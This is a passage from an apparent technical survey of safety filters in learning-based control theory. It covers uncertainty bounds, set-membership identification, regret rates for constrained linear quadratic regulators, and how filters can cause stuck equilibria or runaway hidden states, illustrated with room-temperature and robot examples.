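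Farokhi and colleagues use the same estimator for systems with several states and inputs. They prove that the margin for model error shrinks to zero if the data are persistently exciting, meaning that every stretch of a fixed length varies enough in every direction. The margin for noise remains. For the room, with a 1% risk per step, it would be 3.5 degrees, but the target is only two degrees from either limit. Under the normal noise they assume, a margin of 0.7 degrees would carry the same risk. They also give a version that estimates the noise from past prediction errors, but it still needs the assumed upper limit to allow for errors in that estimate.

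### Discarding what the data contradict

If the noise has a known bound, each reading can rule out parameters with certainty. In this method, called set-membership identification, the filter starts with the prior set and, after each reading, discards every parameter that could not have produced it under any noise within the bound.

Suppose the disturbance is at most half a degree. The room is at 22 °C, the equipment adds 0.8 kilowatts, and an hour later the room is at 21.9 °C. So x is 1, u is 0.8 and x' is 0.9, and the true pair must satisfy

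0.4 ≤ a + 0.8b ≤ 1.4.

No pair in the installer's box gives a value below 0.4, but the corner a = 1.0, b = 0.6 gives 1.48. The reading rules out that corner, along with a triangle that makes up a tenth of the box. That corner had limited heating at 22 °C, so the upper limit on the input at that temperature rises from 0.83 to 0.97 kilowatts.

The gain depends on keeping the exact shape of the remaining set. The smallest box around that set is the original box, so a program that stored only the ranges of a and b could not narrow either range after this reading. However, the description of the exact shape can grow with every reading, while least squares only needs to update a few running sums.

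Most readings don't rule out any pair in the box, because a reading is informative here only when the disturbance is close to its bound. If the room had warmed to 22.3 °C, as the middle values predict, every pair would have remained possible.

If the noise bound holds, set-membership identification guarantees that the true pair stays in the set, and the set never grows. Least squares always leaves some chance that the true pair is outside the box, and more data can make the box larger, as the first column of the table shows. Because the theorem covers all times at once, a filter can prevent this growth by keeping the overlap of all the boxes so far. But least squares also works with normal noise, which set-membership identification can't handle because normal noise has no bound.

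### Choosing safe experiments

In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) study a learner that chooses the starting state of each experiment instead of waiting for informative readings. Every experiment must be safe for all the models that fit the prior knowledge and the data so far.

One of their examples has two state variables, each of which must stay between 1 and 3. There is no noise, and the next state is

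x₁' = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂, x₂' = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂.

The learner starts with the bounds that a₁₁ and a₂₂ are between 1 and 2 and the other two coefficients are between 0 and 1. At first, (1, 1) is the only safe starting state, because any larger state could take a variable past 3.

From (1, 1), the system moves to (1, 2). The first equation now has only one solution, a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0, but the second gives only a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 2. That is enough to show that other starting states are safe, such as (2, 1). From there the system moves to (2, 3), which gives a₂₁ = 1 and a₂₂ = 1. A learner that had to fix all its experiments in advance could only have repeated the first one, and would never have determined a₂₁ and a₂₂.

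For linear systems without noise, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that either identifies the system in at most n experiments, where n is the number of state variables, or proves that safe identification is impossible. Identification generally takes n experiments even without the safety requirement, so safety doesn't increase the number of experiments, though it can increase their total cost. In 100 random four-variable problems where some starting states cost more than others, the algorithm always needed four experiments, and choosing each one after seeing the result of the last had a lower average cost than planning all four in advance.

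With bounded disturbances, a linear program can still find every starting state that is safe for the next step, but the learner can no longer expect to identify the system exactly. For safety over two steps, Ahmadi and colleagues solve the problem exactly when the prior set is an ellipsoid, but they don't expect an exact tractable method for three or more steps. For unlimited time, they compute a smaller set of starting states that are certain to be safe.

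### Buffers that follow the tracking error

Adaptive controllers can work without learning the true parameters. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* uses a reference model, a simulated system with known dynamics that runs alongside the real one. The controller adjusts its parameter estimates to make the real system follow the simulation. The tracking error is the difference between the two states, which the controller can measure at every moment.

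The filter changes the commands sent to the simulation so that the simulated state stays farther from the limit than the current tracking error. If the real room is 0.3 degrees warmer than the simulated one, the simulated room must stay at least 0.3 degrees below the limit. The paper proves that the tracking error goes to zero and the buffer shrinks to a small preset size, even if the data are not varied. The proportional readings above suggest why this is possible. While the controller uses u = −2x, a correct value of a − 2b is enough to predict the temperature perfectly, even if the separate estimates of a and b are wrong.

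The method still requires the parameters to be constant and to lie in a known bounded set. The largest possible tracking error depends on how wrong the initial parameter estimates are, and one of the paper's two designs needs a safe set that is large compared with that error. The control input must also be able to cancel the unknown effects. This excludes, for example, a gust of wind that directly changes a vehicle's position when the motors control only its acceleration.

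In their 2026 paper on adaptive systems, Autenrieb and colleagues derive the margin from worst-case bounds. One part is proportional to the tracking error. The other multiplies fixed bounds on the parameter errors by the size of the state and the command, so it remains even when tracking is perfect. The filter is therefore always more restrictive than one designed with the true parameter values.

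The paper tests the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around a sphere, with errors in its dynamics and actuators. Two filters that made no allowance for these errors let the quadrotor hit the sphere. Two earlier adaptive filters kept it safe but made it oscillate, which the paper attributes to the filter and the adaptive controller working against each other. The new filter kept it safe on a smoother path.

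### Measurement errors of unknown size

The filter described so far uses the exact current state. In practice it has only an estimate from sensors, and the designer may not know how large the estimate's error can be. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, design a filter that doesn't need a bound on this error.

They add a margin to the barrier condition that depends on how strongly the input affects the barrier function h. If y is the length of ∇h·g, the condition becomes

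ḣ ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y²,

where the designer picks γ₁ and γ₂, and α is again the function that limits the approach to the edge. Suppose the actuators deliver an input that differs from the command by at most d. If d is no larger than γ₁, the system stays in the original safe set. If d is larger, the system stays in an enlarged set, whose size the designer can calculate for any d.

In the continuous-time room, with α(h) = 0.5h and both constants equal to 0.2, the margin lowers the heating limit by 0.3 kilowatts. The temperature is certain to stay below 23 °C if the heater's output is off by at most 0.2 kilowatts. If it is off by up to 0.5 kilowatts, the temperature can reach at most about 23.2 °C.

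A measurement error has the same effect as an actuator error, because a wrong temperature reading makes the filter apply the wrong input. In the room, the heating limit changes by 0.8 kilowatts per degree. If the nominal controller's heating input is constant, a thermometer error of a quarter of a degree changes the filtered input by at most 0.2 kilowatts, which the margin covers.

Larger constants usually give more protection, but they also make the filter more cautious and can make it react more sharply to small changes in the estimate, which magnifies measurement errors. In a simulation of a robot in a corridor with a measurement error of 0.1, an ordinary barrier filter let the robot cross the boundary. With both constants set to 2, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow its intended path.

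The designer can build the filter without an error bound, but still needs one to know which guarantee applies. A wrong guess at the bound does limited damage. An earlier method, the measurement-robust barrier function, builds a known bound into the filter and guarantees nothing if the actual error is larger. In one simulation that started slightly outside the safe set, the state grew without limit under the earlier method once the error was large enough, while the new filter kept it bounded. The new filter's guarantee assumes that the actuators are strong enough to deliver whatever the condition requires.

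### When the bound is wrong

The main objection to all these filters is that their safety guarantee depends on the uncertainty bound being correct. A bound can be wrong in several ways, and each affects the filter differently.

Suppose the engineer understates the noise, believing that the disturbance in the room never exceeds 0.3 degrees when it can reach 0.5. The filter then calculates from the 21.9 °C reading that a + 0.8b is at most 1.2. This excludes the true pair, a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and leaves a small triangle in the opposite corner of the box. Because the triangle is small, the parameters appear to be known precisely. At 22 °C the filter allows up to 1.8 kilowatts of heat, compared with 0.97 under the correct noise bound, and the room can reach 23.3 °C.

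Understating the disturbance bound leaves the filter too little margin for the next disturbance and makes the uncertainty set inferred from past data too small. In least squares, understating α has the same two effects, because it shrinks both the noise margin and the set's radius.

**Drifting parameters.** The least-squares radius is derived for constant a and b. Suppose that after 4,000 varied readings a worn valve reduces b from 0.5 to 0.3. After 400 more readings, the estimate of b is still 0.48, because the old readings outnumber the new ones ten to one. The radius has also shrunk slightly, so the filter's range for b is about 0.39 to 0.58, which excludes the true value of 0.3.

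A filter can discard old readings, but with fewer readings the uncertainty is larger. Keeping only the last 400 increases the radius from 0.10 to 0.31, and the filter still assumes that the parameters stay constant for 17 days. Another option is to enlarge the set at every step by the most the parameters could have changed, but the designer must then supply another bound, on the rate of change.

**Wrong model structure.** Suppose the room has underfloor heating that delivers heat an hour late, but the model treats its effect as immediate. To collect varied data, the controller alternates between +1 and −1 kilowatt every hour. Each hour's warming then comes from the previous command, which was the opposite of the current one. The least-squares estimate of b is therefore −0.5, which would mean that heating cools the room. More data only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong value.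 If the commands were random, the estimate would settle near zero.

No value of (a, b) describes this system, so a larger box wouldn't really solve the problem. The model needs another state variable, or the error bound has to include the effect of the delay. The balancing robot in the previous section had a milder form of this problem, because its error bound left out the nonlinear terms.

Designers can protect themselves with a generous bound, but only until the set becomes so large that the filter runs out of admissible inputs.

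### What monitoring can detect

Some wrong bounds are detectable. In set-membership identification, a reading that contradicts every remaining pair leaves the set empty, which proves that at least one assumption is false. After the engineer's mistake above, a second hour at 22 °C with 0.8 kilowatts of heat would empty the set if the room warmed to more than 22.5 °C. The error caused by the underfloor heating would also be detectable, because an estimate of −0.5 with a small radius is incompatible with the installer's range for b.

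If the filter had an admissible input and the temperature still breaks the limit, the set always becomes empty, because every remaining parameter pair predicted a safe temperature under every allowed disturbance. But this alarm may come only once the limit is broken. If the controller had used the full 1.8 kilowatts, the first reading to contradict the set would have been above 23 °C.

With unbounded noise, no single reading can prove the model wrong, but a monitor can check whether prediction errors are larger than expected or follow a pattern. Farokhi and colleagues calculate these errors to estimate the noise, and a monitor could also use them to test the model. Conformal calibration, described in a later section, uses recorded errors to set the margin.

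Monitoring provides only weak evidence about rare disturbances. If 1,000 independent hourly readings contain no disturbance above the assumed bound, the 95% confidence interval still includes rates of up to 0.3% of hours, or about once every two weeks.

It also can't test the model under conditions the system never reaches. Suppose the controller always uses u = −0.5x, and the true pair is a = 1.0 and b = 0.7, which is outside the installer's box. The next deviation is then 0.65x plus noise, exactly as the middle values of 0.9 and 0.5 predict, so the prediction errors show no problem while the controller keeps to this rule. Now suppose that at 22 °C it requests a kilowatt of heat because electricity is cheap. The filter allows 0.83 kilowatts, and the expected next deviation is 1.58 degrees, above the limit of 1.5.

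A filter matters most when the controller does something unusual, which is also when the filter has the least data. Small random pushes also help, because they test the model in directions the controller would not otherwise explore. When a monitor raises an alarm, the filter can return to a wider uncertainty set or hand over to a backup controller, provided the backup doesn't rely on the same faulty bound.

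## What filtering costs a learner and what it reveals

A filter raises the cost of a learning controller's run because it sometimes replaces the action the learner estimates to be best. It also changes the data, because a clipped action differs from the one the learner's own rule would have produced. Schiffer and Janson analyse both effects for the scalar system and find that when the filter intervenes often, the learner gains enough information from the clipped actions to offset the added cost.

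### The learning problem

Each step adds a penalty of q x² + r u², where q and r are known weights. For the room, the first term stands for discomfort and the second for energy. If a and b are known and there are no limits, this is the linear quadratic regulator problem, and the best controller has the form u = −Kx. Weighting energy more heavily lowers the best gain K. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and q = 1, it falls from 0.5 when r is about 1.6 to 0.1 when r is about 18.

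The learner doesn't know a and b, but it must keep the expected next state within its limits from the first step while keeping the total cost low. Schiffer and Janson measure its performance by regret, the run's total cost minus the expected cost of the best controller in some class that knows a and b. The probability that the learner ever breaks the limits must shrink faster than 1/T for a run of T steps.

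The theorems describe how regret grows with T, ignoring constant factors and powers of log T. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, which average 0.001 and 0.01 per step. No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √T in general, because a problem with very loose limits is the same as one with no limits, and other researchers have proved that regret in that problem must grow at least as fast as √T.

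### Which controllers to compare with

A regret bound means little if the comparison class is weak. Earlier work compared the learner with safe linear controllers, which follow u = −Kx at every state and never break the limits. Requiring this rules out many sensible gains K.

In the room, a linear controller with gain K multiplies the deviation by p = a − bK each hour, and disturbances shift it by up to half a degree. The deviation can build up to 0.5/(1 − p), so the expected next deviation stays within 1.5 degrees only if p is at most 0.75. This requires a gain of at least 0.3, even if energy is so expensive that a gain of 0.1 would be best.

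Unequal limits make this worse. If the expected deviation may fall to −3 but rise only to 0.5, a safe linear controller needs a gain of at least 0.8. Because the controller is linear, it must then correct a cold room as strongly as a warm one, even though the cold limit is much farther away.

Schiffer and Janson instead use the truncated linear controllers, which clip −Kx to the range that is safe under the true a and b. The gain K can be anything from (a − 1)/b, which leaves a deviation unchanged, to a/b, which removes it in one step. The class includes every safe linear controller with a gain in this range, because clipping never changes its actions. It also includes the controller with a gain of 0.1 that corrects little most of the time and more strongly near a limit.

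The difference is even larger with unbounded noise. The only safe linear controller is u = −(a/b)x, because any other gain breaks a limit when the state is far enough from zero. With a = b = q = r = 1, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and limits of −3 and 3 on the expected next state, this controller has an average cost of 2 per step. A truncated controller with a gain of 0.618 has an average cost of about 1.62 and almost never needs clipping. A learner could therefore have no regret against the linear class and still have a cost 24% higher than the truncated controller's, a difference of about 380,000 over a million steps.

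### The algorithm

The algorithm in Schiffer and Janson (2024) starts with a warm-up of 1/ν² steps, where ν is a small number that depends on T. During the warm-up, the learner runs its safe starting controller and adds a random push of 1/log(T) up or down, which is about 0.07 when T is a million. The push can move the expected next state by b/log(T), so the controller must leave at least that much margin at both limits.

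The rest of the run consists of rounds, each as long as everything before it. With T at one million and ν at 0.01, the warm-up takes 10,000 steps, and new rounds start at steps 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and so on. The learner therefore has to update its model only seven times. At the start of each round, it does the following:

1. It estimates a and b by least squares from all the data so far and computes the radius ε of the box around the estimate.
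2. It finds the gain K that would be best for a truncated linear controller if the estimate were exact. This is the certainty-equivalent step.
3. For the rest of the round, it computes −Kx at every step and clips it to the admissible interval for the whole box.

The learner chooses the gain as if the model were right, and only the clipping accounts for possible model error. The estimator must use the action the system received, because using the learner's proposed action would bias the estimates whenever the filter changed it.

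### Where the T^(2/3) rate comes from

Each step of the warm-up can add a fixed amount to the regret against the best controller, so the warm-up, which lasts about 1/ν² steps, adds about 1/ν² in total. After n steps with random pushes, the error in the estimates of a and b is about 1/√n, so it is about ν when the warm-up ends.

This error increases regret in two ways. The learner uses a gain that is best for slightly wrong parameters, and the filter clips to limits that are slightly too tight. Schiffer and Janson bound both increases by about ν per step, or Tν over the run. Random variation in the noise adds about √T, because regret compares the actual cost with an expected one.

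A longer warm-up costs more at the start and less later. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the trade-off looks like this.

| ν | Warm-up cost, 1/ν² | Later cost, Tν |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.03 | 1,111 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.003 | 111,111 | 3,000 |

The two costs balance when 1/ν² = Tν, which gives ν = T^(−1/3) and a total of about T^(2/3).

The bound of ν per step depends on two continuity conditions. First, the best controller for a slightly wrong model must have only a slightly higher cost than the best controller for the true one. Second, a small change to the current state must have only a small effect on the total cost of the rest of the run. Without the second condition, the added cost from one clipped action could keep growing long after the clipping. The 2024 paper proves its results for any one-parameter class of clipped controllers that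 meets these conditions, but gives no example. The 2025 paper proves that truncated linear controllers meet them.

### Earlier routes to the same rate

*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) had already achieved regret of order T^(2/3) for systems with many states and inputs. It assumes bounded noise and measures regret against the best safe linear controller. Its algorithm also explores with random inputs for part of each round, then stops exploring.

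The learner has less regret if it explores hard for T^(2/3) steps and then stops, because the random inputs add regret only during those steps. If it instead adds random inputs of size η throughout the run, its model error is about 1/(η√T), and its regret per step is about η plus that error. The best choice of η is then T^(−1/4), which gives a total regret of about T^(3/4). Over a million steps, that is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for the learner that stops exploring.

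Li and colleagues compute a set of policies that are safe for every model in the uncertainty set and choose one from it, instead of clipping actions. Changing from one safe policy to another can still break a limit, because the state depends on what earlier policies did. Their algorithm therefore moves gradually from the old policy to the new one through a policy that belongs to both the old and new safe sets. A scalar clipping filter checks each action at the current state, so it can change its gain at any moment.

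Schiffer and Janson also credit a T^(2/3) regret bound to *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018), but that paper does not state one. Its method adds bounded random inputs to a robust linear controller for N steps, then designs one final controller from the data. The final controller's extra cost per step is about 1/√N plus a second term that comes from satisfying tighter limits. If the second term shrinks as fast as the first, the total extra cost over T steps, including exploration, is about N + T/√N. This total is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), where it is also about T^(2/3).

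If the best controller stays strictly inside its limits, the second term disappears once the model is accurate enough, but if the controller touches a limit, the term stays positive however small the model error. In an example with two state variables, Dean and colleagues found that the tightened problem had no solution for model errors of 0.05 or more, but for errors of 0.03 or less its solution was nearly as good as the best controller.

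### What a clipped action reveals

The filter's interventions produce data, but the T^(2/3) argument counts each one only as a loss and assumes that the learner stops gaining accuracy after the warm-up.

As the previous section explained, a controller that always uses u = −Kx can learn only the combination a − bK. Suppose the room's controller uses u = −0.5x, the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and there is no noise. At 22 °C the controller removes 0.5 kilowatts, and the next deviation is 0.65. This gives the equation

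a − 0.5b = 0.65.

At 23 °C the same rule would remove one kilowatt and give the same equation multiplied by two.

But the filter doesn't allow this action. For the installer's box, the upper limit on the input at 23 °C is −1.25 kilowatts, so the filter clips −1 to −1.25. The next deviation is 1.175, and the second equation becomes

2a − 1.25b = 1.175.

Subtracting twice the first equation leaves −0.25b = −0.125, so b is 0.5 and a is 0.9. One intervention has separated the two parameters.

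This works because the clipped action is not proportional to the state. In this part of the room's range, the upper limit is 3.75 − 2.5x, which has a constant term. Two clipped actions at different temperatures would be enough, even without an unclipped one.

With noise, the learner gets much less information from a single intervention. A disturbance of 0.1 degrees in the second reading would move the estimate of b from 0.5 to 0.1. The learner has to average over many interventions, and its error shrinks as one over the square root of their number. Even so, one intervention separates a from b about as well as 12 warm-up steps, because information grows with the square of the action's difference from the controller's rule. That difference is 0.25 kilowatts for the clipped action and about 0.07 for the random push in a million-step run.

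Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". The intervention still worsens performance, but the learner needs the intervention anyway to stay safe, so it doesn't have to add random inputs to explore after the warm-up.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

If the filter intervenes in a fixed fraction of steps, the error after t steps is about 1/√t. A round of length n then has a cost of about n × 1/√n = √n. Each round is twice as long as the one before, so the cost per round grows by a factor of √2, and the sum over all rounds is at most about 3.4 times the cost of the final round. The total is therefore about √T. The warm-up can also be shorter, at √T steps.

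The 2024 paper proves this rate only if the noise is large compared with the limits. One step's disturbance must have a fixed chance of carrying the state from the lower limit past the point where the upper limit forces an intervention. Normal noise meets this condition if the limits stay fixed as T grows, but bounded noise may not. With the energy-saving gain of 0.1, a filter that knew the room's parameters would start clipping at a deviation of 1.76 degrees. Reaching that point from an expected deviation of −1.5 would take a disturbance of 3.26 degrees in one hour, and the largest possible is 0.5.

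A run of smaller disturbances can have the same effect. If the room starts at 21 °C and disturbances add half a degree each hour, its deviation passes 1.76 degrees after five hours. Schiffer and Janson's 2025 paper, presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026, uses this idea. When the filter isn't intervening, the state has a fixed chance of rising by a fixed amount at the next step. It can rise this way only a limited number of times before it reaches the clipping point, so the filter keeps intervening.

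The learner must also avoid choosing a gain so cautious that the filter rarely acts. The 2025 algorithm selects the pair (a, b) in its current box whose best controller leaves the largest share of a deviation uncorrected. The state then drifts closer to the limit, where the filter intervenes and produces useful data.

### When the filter rarely intervenes

Suppose energy is cheaper and the best gain is 0.5. Starting from 21 °C, half-degree disturbances can never push the room more than 1.43 degrees from its target. The filter doesn't intervene even with the installer's wide box, so the learner gets no exploration from its interventions.

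In this case it doesn't need any, because errors add less to the cost. Without limits, the cost is nearly flat around the best gain. In the example with a = b = q = r = 1, a gain that is off by 0.1 adds 0.028 to the cost per step, and one that is off by 0.05 adds 0.007. Halving the error cuts the added cost to about a quarter, so an error of T^(−1/4) from a warm-up of √T steps adds about 1/√T per step, and √T over the run.

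When the best action lies on a limit, the cost is still falling as the action approaches it. A limit that is too tight by a small amount ε therefore raises the cost by an amount proportional to ε.

After the warm-up, Schiffer and Janson's 2025 algorithm classifies the noise as small or large. The noise counts as large if the highest state the system can reach, D_U + w̄, exceeds the state at which the best unconstrained gain F would need clipping, D_U/(â − b̂F). For the room, these are 2 and 2.31 degrees with a gain of 0.5, so the noise is small. With a gain of 0.1 they are 2 and 1.76 degrees, so it is large. Unbounded noise always counts as large.

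The difficult cases lie near the boundary, where interventions are too rare for the learner to learn much from them but still add to the cost. The algorithm treats the noise as small if the highest reachable state exceeds the clipping point by at most a constant times T^(−1/4). The filter then intervenes only when the state lands in a strip of about that width, which happens with a probability of about T^(−1/4). Each correction is also small, because the state is barely past the clipping point, and adds about T^(−1/4) to the cost. If T is 100 million steps, T^(−1/4) is 0.01, so the interventions add about 100 million × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10,000 in total, which is √T.

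The table shows why the rates come out as they do.

| Situation | Error in a and b after t steps | Cost per step of an error ε | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | t^(−1/4) | ε² | √T |
| Limits that rarely matter | T^(−1/4) | about ε² | √T |
| Limits that often matter | t^(−1/2) | about ε | √T |
| Warm-up data only, any limits | T^(−1/3) | about ε | T^(2/3) |

The 2025 result covers any noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It improves on T^(2/3) even though it compares the learner with a stronger class of controllers.

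### Scaling back a policy in many dimensions

Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026) reach √T regret for systems with many states and inputs in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic*. They use a different kind of constraint and don't clip individual actions.

In this setting, the noise is normally distributed, and each limit on the state or input must hold with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. For a normally distributed quantity with mean zero, this is the same as a limit on its standard deviation. If the room's deviation must stay below 2 degrees with 99% probability, its standard deviation can be at most 0.86 degrees. The learner can therefore plan with the covariance matrix of the states and inputs, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. Both the cost and the safety limits are linear in this matrix.

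The algorithm updates its policy in three steps:

1. It finds the cheapest covariance that any plausible model would allow. This choice is optimistic about the model, so it may not be safe.
2. It mixes this covariance with that of a policy already known to be safe, using as much of the optimistic one as it can while still verifying the limits.
3. It works out the linear policy that should produce the mixture and moves toward it slowly.

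The safe policy is to do nothing, which the theorem assumes keeps the system stable and within the limits by some margin. For the room with a noise standard deviation of 0.25 degrees, leaving the equipment off gives a temperature standard deviation of 0.57 degrees, so the assumption holds. If doing nothing isn't safe, the designer can first add a safe linear controller.

The performance lost by scaling back depends on how uncertain the model is in the directions the policy uses. The learner collects data about those directions as it uses the policy, which reduces the uncertainty. Hutchinson and colleagues show that the total loss over a run of length T is therefore about √T.

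Their guarantee is weaker than the filter's because it allows some violations. With δ at 1%, the system may exceed a limit in an average of 10,000 out of every million steps. The constraint also averages over all the states the system might be in. If a large disturbance pushes the room to 23 °C, the policy responds with its usual gain, even if the next temperature is then likely to break the limit. A clipping filter would respond to the current temperature and make a stronger correction.

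The next table compares the main results. "Thin-tailed" means that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

| Work | System | Noise | What must stay within limits | Comparison class | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Many dimensions | Bounded | State and input, for every disturbance | Safe linear controllers | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | Scalar | Thin-tailed | Expected next state | Clipped controllers that meet the continuity conditions | T^(2/3), or √T if the noise is large |
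| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | Scalar | Thin-tailed | Expected next state | Truncated linear controllers | √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Many dimensions | Normal | Each state and input limit, with probability 1 − δ | Linear controllers that meet the same limits | √T |

Neither of the last two results is better in every respect. The 2025 paper compares its learner with a stronger class of controllers and checks every action, but it covers only systems with one state and one input. Hutchinson and colleagues cover systems with multiple states and inputs, but they compare their learner only with linear controllers.

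All four learners start with substantial knowledge. Li and colleagues need a small initial uncertainty set, and Schiffer and Janson need a prior box and a safe starting controller. Hutchinson and colleagues replace the box with a bound on the overall size of the system's matrices, but still need a policy that is safe from the start.

### What the theorems leave out

The regret rates describe very long runs, and the factors they hide can be enormous. One step in the 2025 proof requires the error in a and b to be below 1/log⁴⁶(T). The warm-up reduces the error to about T^(−1/4), which meets this requirement only once T exceeds about 10^574. The requirement probably comes more from the proof method than from the algorithm, but because of it we can't use the theorem to predict the regret of any real run.

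The same problem affects the claim that interventions are frequent. In the earlier example with a = b = 1, normal noise and a gain of 0.618, if the limits on the expected next state are −1 and 1, the controller's action needs clipping in roughly 1.5% of steps, which is enough to learn from. If the limits are −3 and 3, it needs clipping about once in 2.6 trillion steps. The theorem applies equally to both cases because each rate is a fixed fraction of steps, but no practical run would contain an intervention in the second case.

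The constants also grow with the dimension of the system. In the bound of Li and colleagues, the leading factor is more than 400 times as large for six states and two inputs as for one state and one input, when each has an upper and a lower limit. The constant of Hutchinson and colleagues is a polynomial in the dimension and several other quantities, including 1/δ, and their theorem applies only to runs above a minimum length that grows in the same way.

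The results for the scalar system assume no input limits, so the equipment can deliver whatever the filter commands. Schiffer and Janson expect that their proofs would carry over to limited inputs if the learner chose a controller with a small buffer at both the state and the input limits, but they leave this to future work. Li and colleagues include hard input limits. Hutchinson and colleagues allow the input to exceed its limit with probability δ, because a linear controller with normal noise will sometimes command an arbitrarily large input. A real motor couldn't deliver such an input, and their theorem doesn't cover that case.

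**Clipping in many dimensions.** With several state variables, it may take more than one step to bring the expected next state back within its limits, as it did for the cart. Schiffer and Janson note that with unbounded noise it is then unclear how to define safety. They expect the T^(2/3) rate to extend to many dimensions if the learner plans with tightened limits instead of clipping. It is an open question whether a filter that corrects each action can reach √T in many dimensions, except perhaps in simple cases where one step is enough and the limits are symmetric.

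Clipping isn't always the best policy over a long run, so a safe controller outside the comparison class can sometimes do better than any controller in it. Nobody has shown that a learner can achieve even T^(2/3) regret against the best of all safe controllers.

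## How the filter changes the behaviour of the system

A filter that makes the smallest safe change at each step doesn't necessarily make the smallest change over a run. The system may also stay safe but fail at its task, for example by stopping short of its target, getting stuck behind an obstacle or oscillating. It can even stay within its limit while another part of its state grows without bound.

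### Stopping short of the target

In this example, the scalar system has â = b̂ = 1, ε = 0.1 and limits of −1 and 1 on the next state. There is no noise and the estimate is exactly right, but the filter still allows only inputs that are safe under every parameter in the uncertainty set. The nominal controller, u = 0.618(2 − x), steers the state toward x = 2, which is outside the limits.

From x = 0, the controller proposes 1.236. The upper limit is 1/1.1 = 0.909, so the filter clips the input and the system moves to 0.909. There r = 1 − 1.1 × 0.909 = 0, so the upper limit on the input is zero. The controller proposes 0.674, the filter clips it to zero, and the system remains at 0.909 from then on. This is short of both the target, which is unsafe, and the true limit of 1.

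With a = b = 1, the system rests only when the input is zero. The upper limit on the input is zero when r = 0, so the resting point is 1/(1 + ε) and the gap to the true limit is ε/(1 + ε). This is about 0.01 for ε = 0.01 and 0.23 for ε = 0.3. The gap comes entirely from the uncertainty in a, because an error in b has no effect when the input is zero.

The resting point, 0.909, is stable. From any state between 0 and 0.909, the upper limit equals the distance to 0.909, so the system returns in one step. From a state x above 0.909, the next state is 1.111 − 0.222x. A deviation of 0.1 above the resting point therefore becomes a deviation of 0.022 below it, which the following step removes.

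If the true values were a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, the same filter would let the system rest at exactly 1, whereas with a = 0.9 and b = 1.1 the system would rest at 0.833. In calm conditions, a controller that aims for 24 °C in the room ends up at 22.34 °C if the middle values of a and b are correct. This is 0.66 degrees below the limit. The filter reserves half a degree of that margin for disturbances and the rest for errors in a and b.

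### Getting stuck behind an obstacle

In more than one dimension, a filter can stop a system that has a safe route to its target. Suppose a robot moves in a plane, and its controller steers it towards the origin by setting its velocity to minus its position. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0). If the robot starts at (5, 0), it drives straight at the obstacle and comes to rest at (3, 0). At that point, the smallest change that keeps the robot safe is to cancel the proposed velocity, so the filter holds it there forever. A slight sideways push at the start would have sent the robot around the obstacle, and the filter would have needed to act only until the robot was past it.

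*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies such unwanted equilibria in continuous time, for nominal controllers that would reach the target from anywhere. It shows that the filter can create them only at points on the edge of the safe set where its correction exactly cancels the nominal motion. Changing the barrier function or its gain doesn't move or remove them.

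The equilibrium at (3, 0) is a saddle. A robot slightly off the axis slides around the obstacle, so a small disturbance frees a stuck robot. If the controller instead corrects sideways errors six times as fast, with velocity (−x, −6y), the equilibrium becomes stable and a small push no longer helps. A robot that starts at (5, 2) then moves toward the axis faster than it can get around the obstacle, and it also ends at (3, 0). Two saddles, at (2.4, 0.92) and (2.4, −0.92), separate the robots that get stuck from those that get past.

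These counts fit a general rule in the paper. With one bounded obstacle in a plane, if every unwanted equilibrium is either a saddle or stable, there is one more saddle than there are stable equilibria, so the total is odd. The best possible case is a single saddle, because no continuous safe controller can bring the robot to its target from every starting point, which makes at least one unwanted equilibrium unavoidable.

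In the paper's example of a limit cycle, a motion that repeats forever, this robot moves in three dimensions and the obstacle is a ball. The nominal controller also makes the robot circle the axis as it approaches. The limit cycle replaces the two saddles and is a circle of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface. A robot that starts near the circle moves away from it, either toward the stable equilibrium or past the ball. No gain removes this limit cycle, whereas in a plane a large enough gain rules out limit cycles in the safe set.

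### Hidden states that run away

The robot at least stays where it is. In other systems, the filter controls the quantity in the safety constraint and the rest of the state diverges. *When are safety filters safe?* gives an example with a position p, its velocity v and a third state z:

ṗ = v, v̇ = u, ż = 3p + v + az.

The constraint is p ≥ 0. When a is −1, the filtered system reaches its target. When a is 1, p stays non-negative but z grows without bound. The unfiltered controller reaches the target in both cases without making p negative. The filter intervenes because p is falling faster than the barrier condition allows.

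With a = 1, z − p grows at a rate of (z − p) + 4p. If z exceeds p, the difference grows at least exponentially under any controller that keeps p non-negative. The filter can push the system into a region from which no safe controller can bring it back.

An engineer can test for this problem by imagining the constrained quantity held at a fixed value and checking whether the rest of the state settles. If it does, the constraint is minimum phase. *When are safety filters safe?* broadens this definition, because a filter only has to keep the constrained quantity non-negative and can vary it to stabilise the rest of the state. But for linear systems with one input, the broader definition reduces to the ordinary one.

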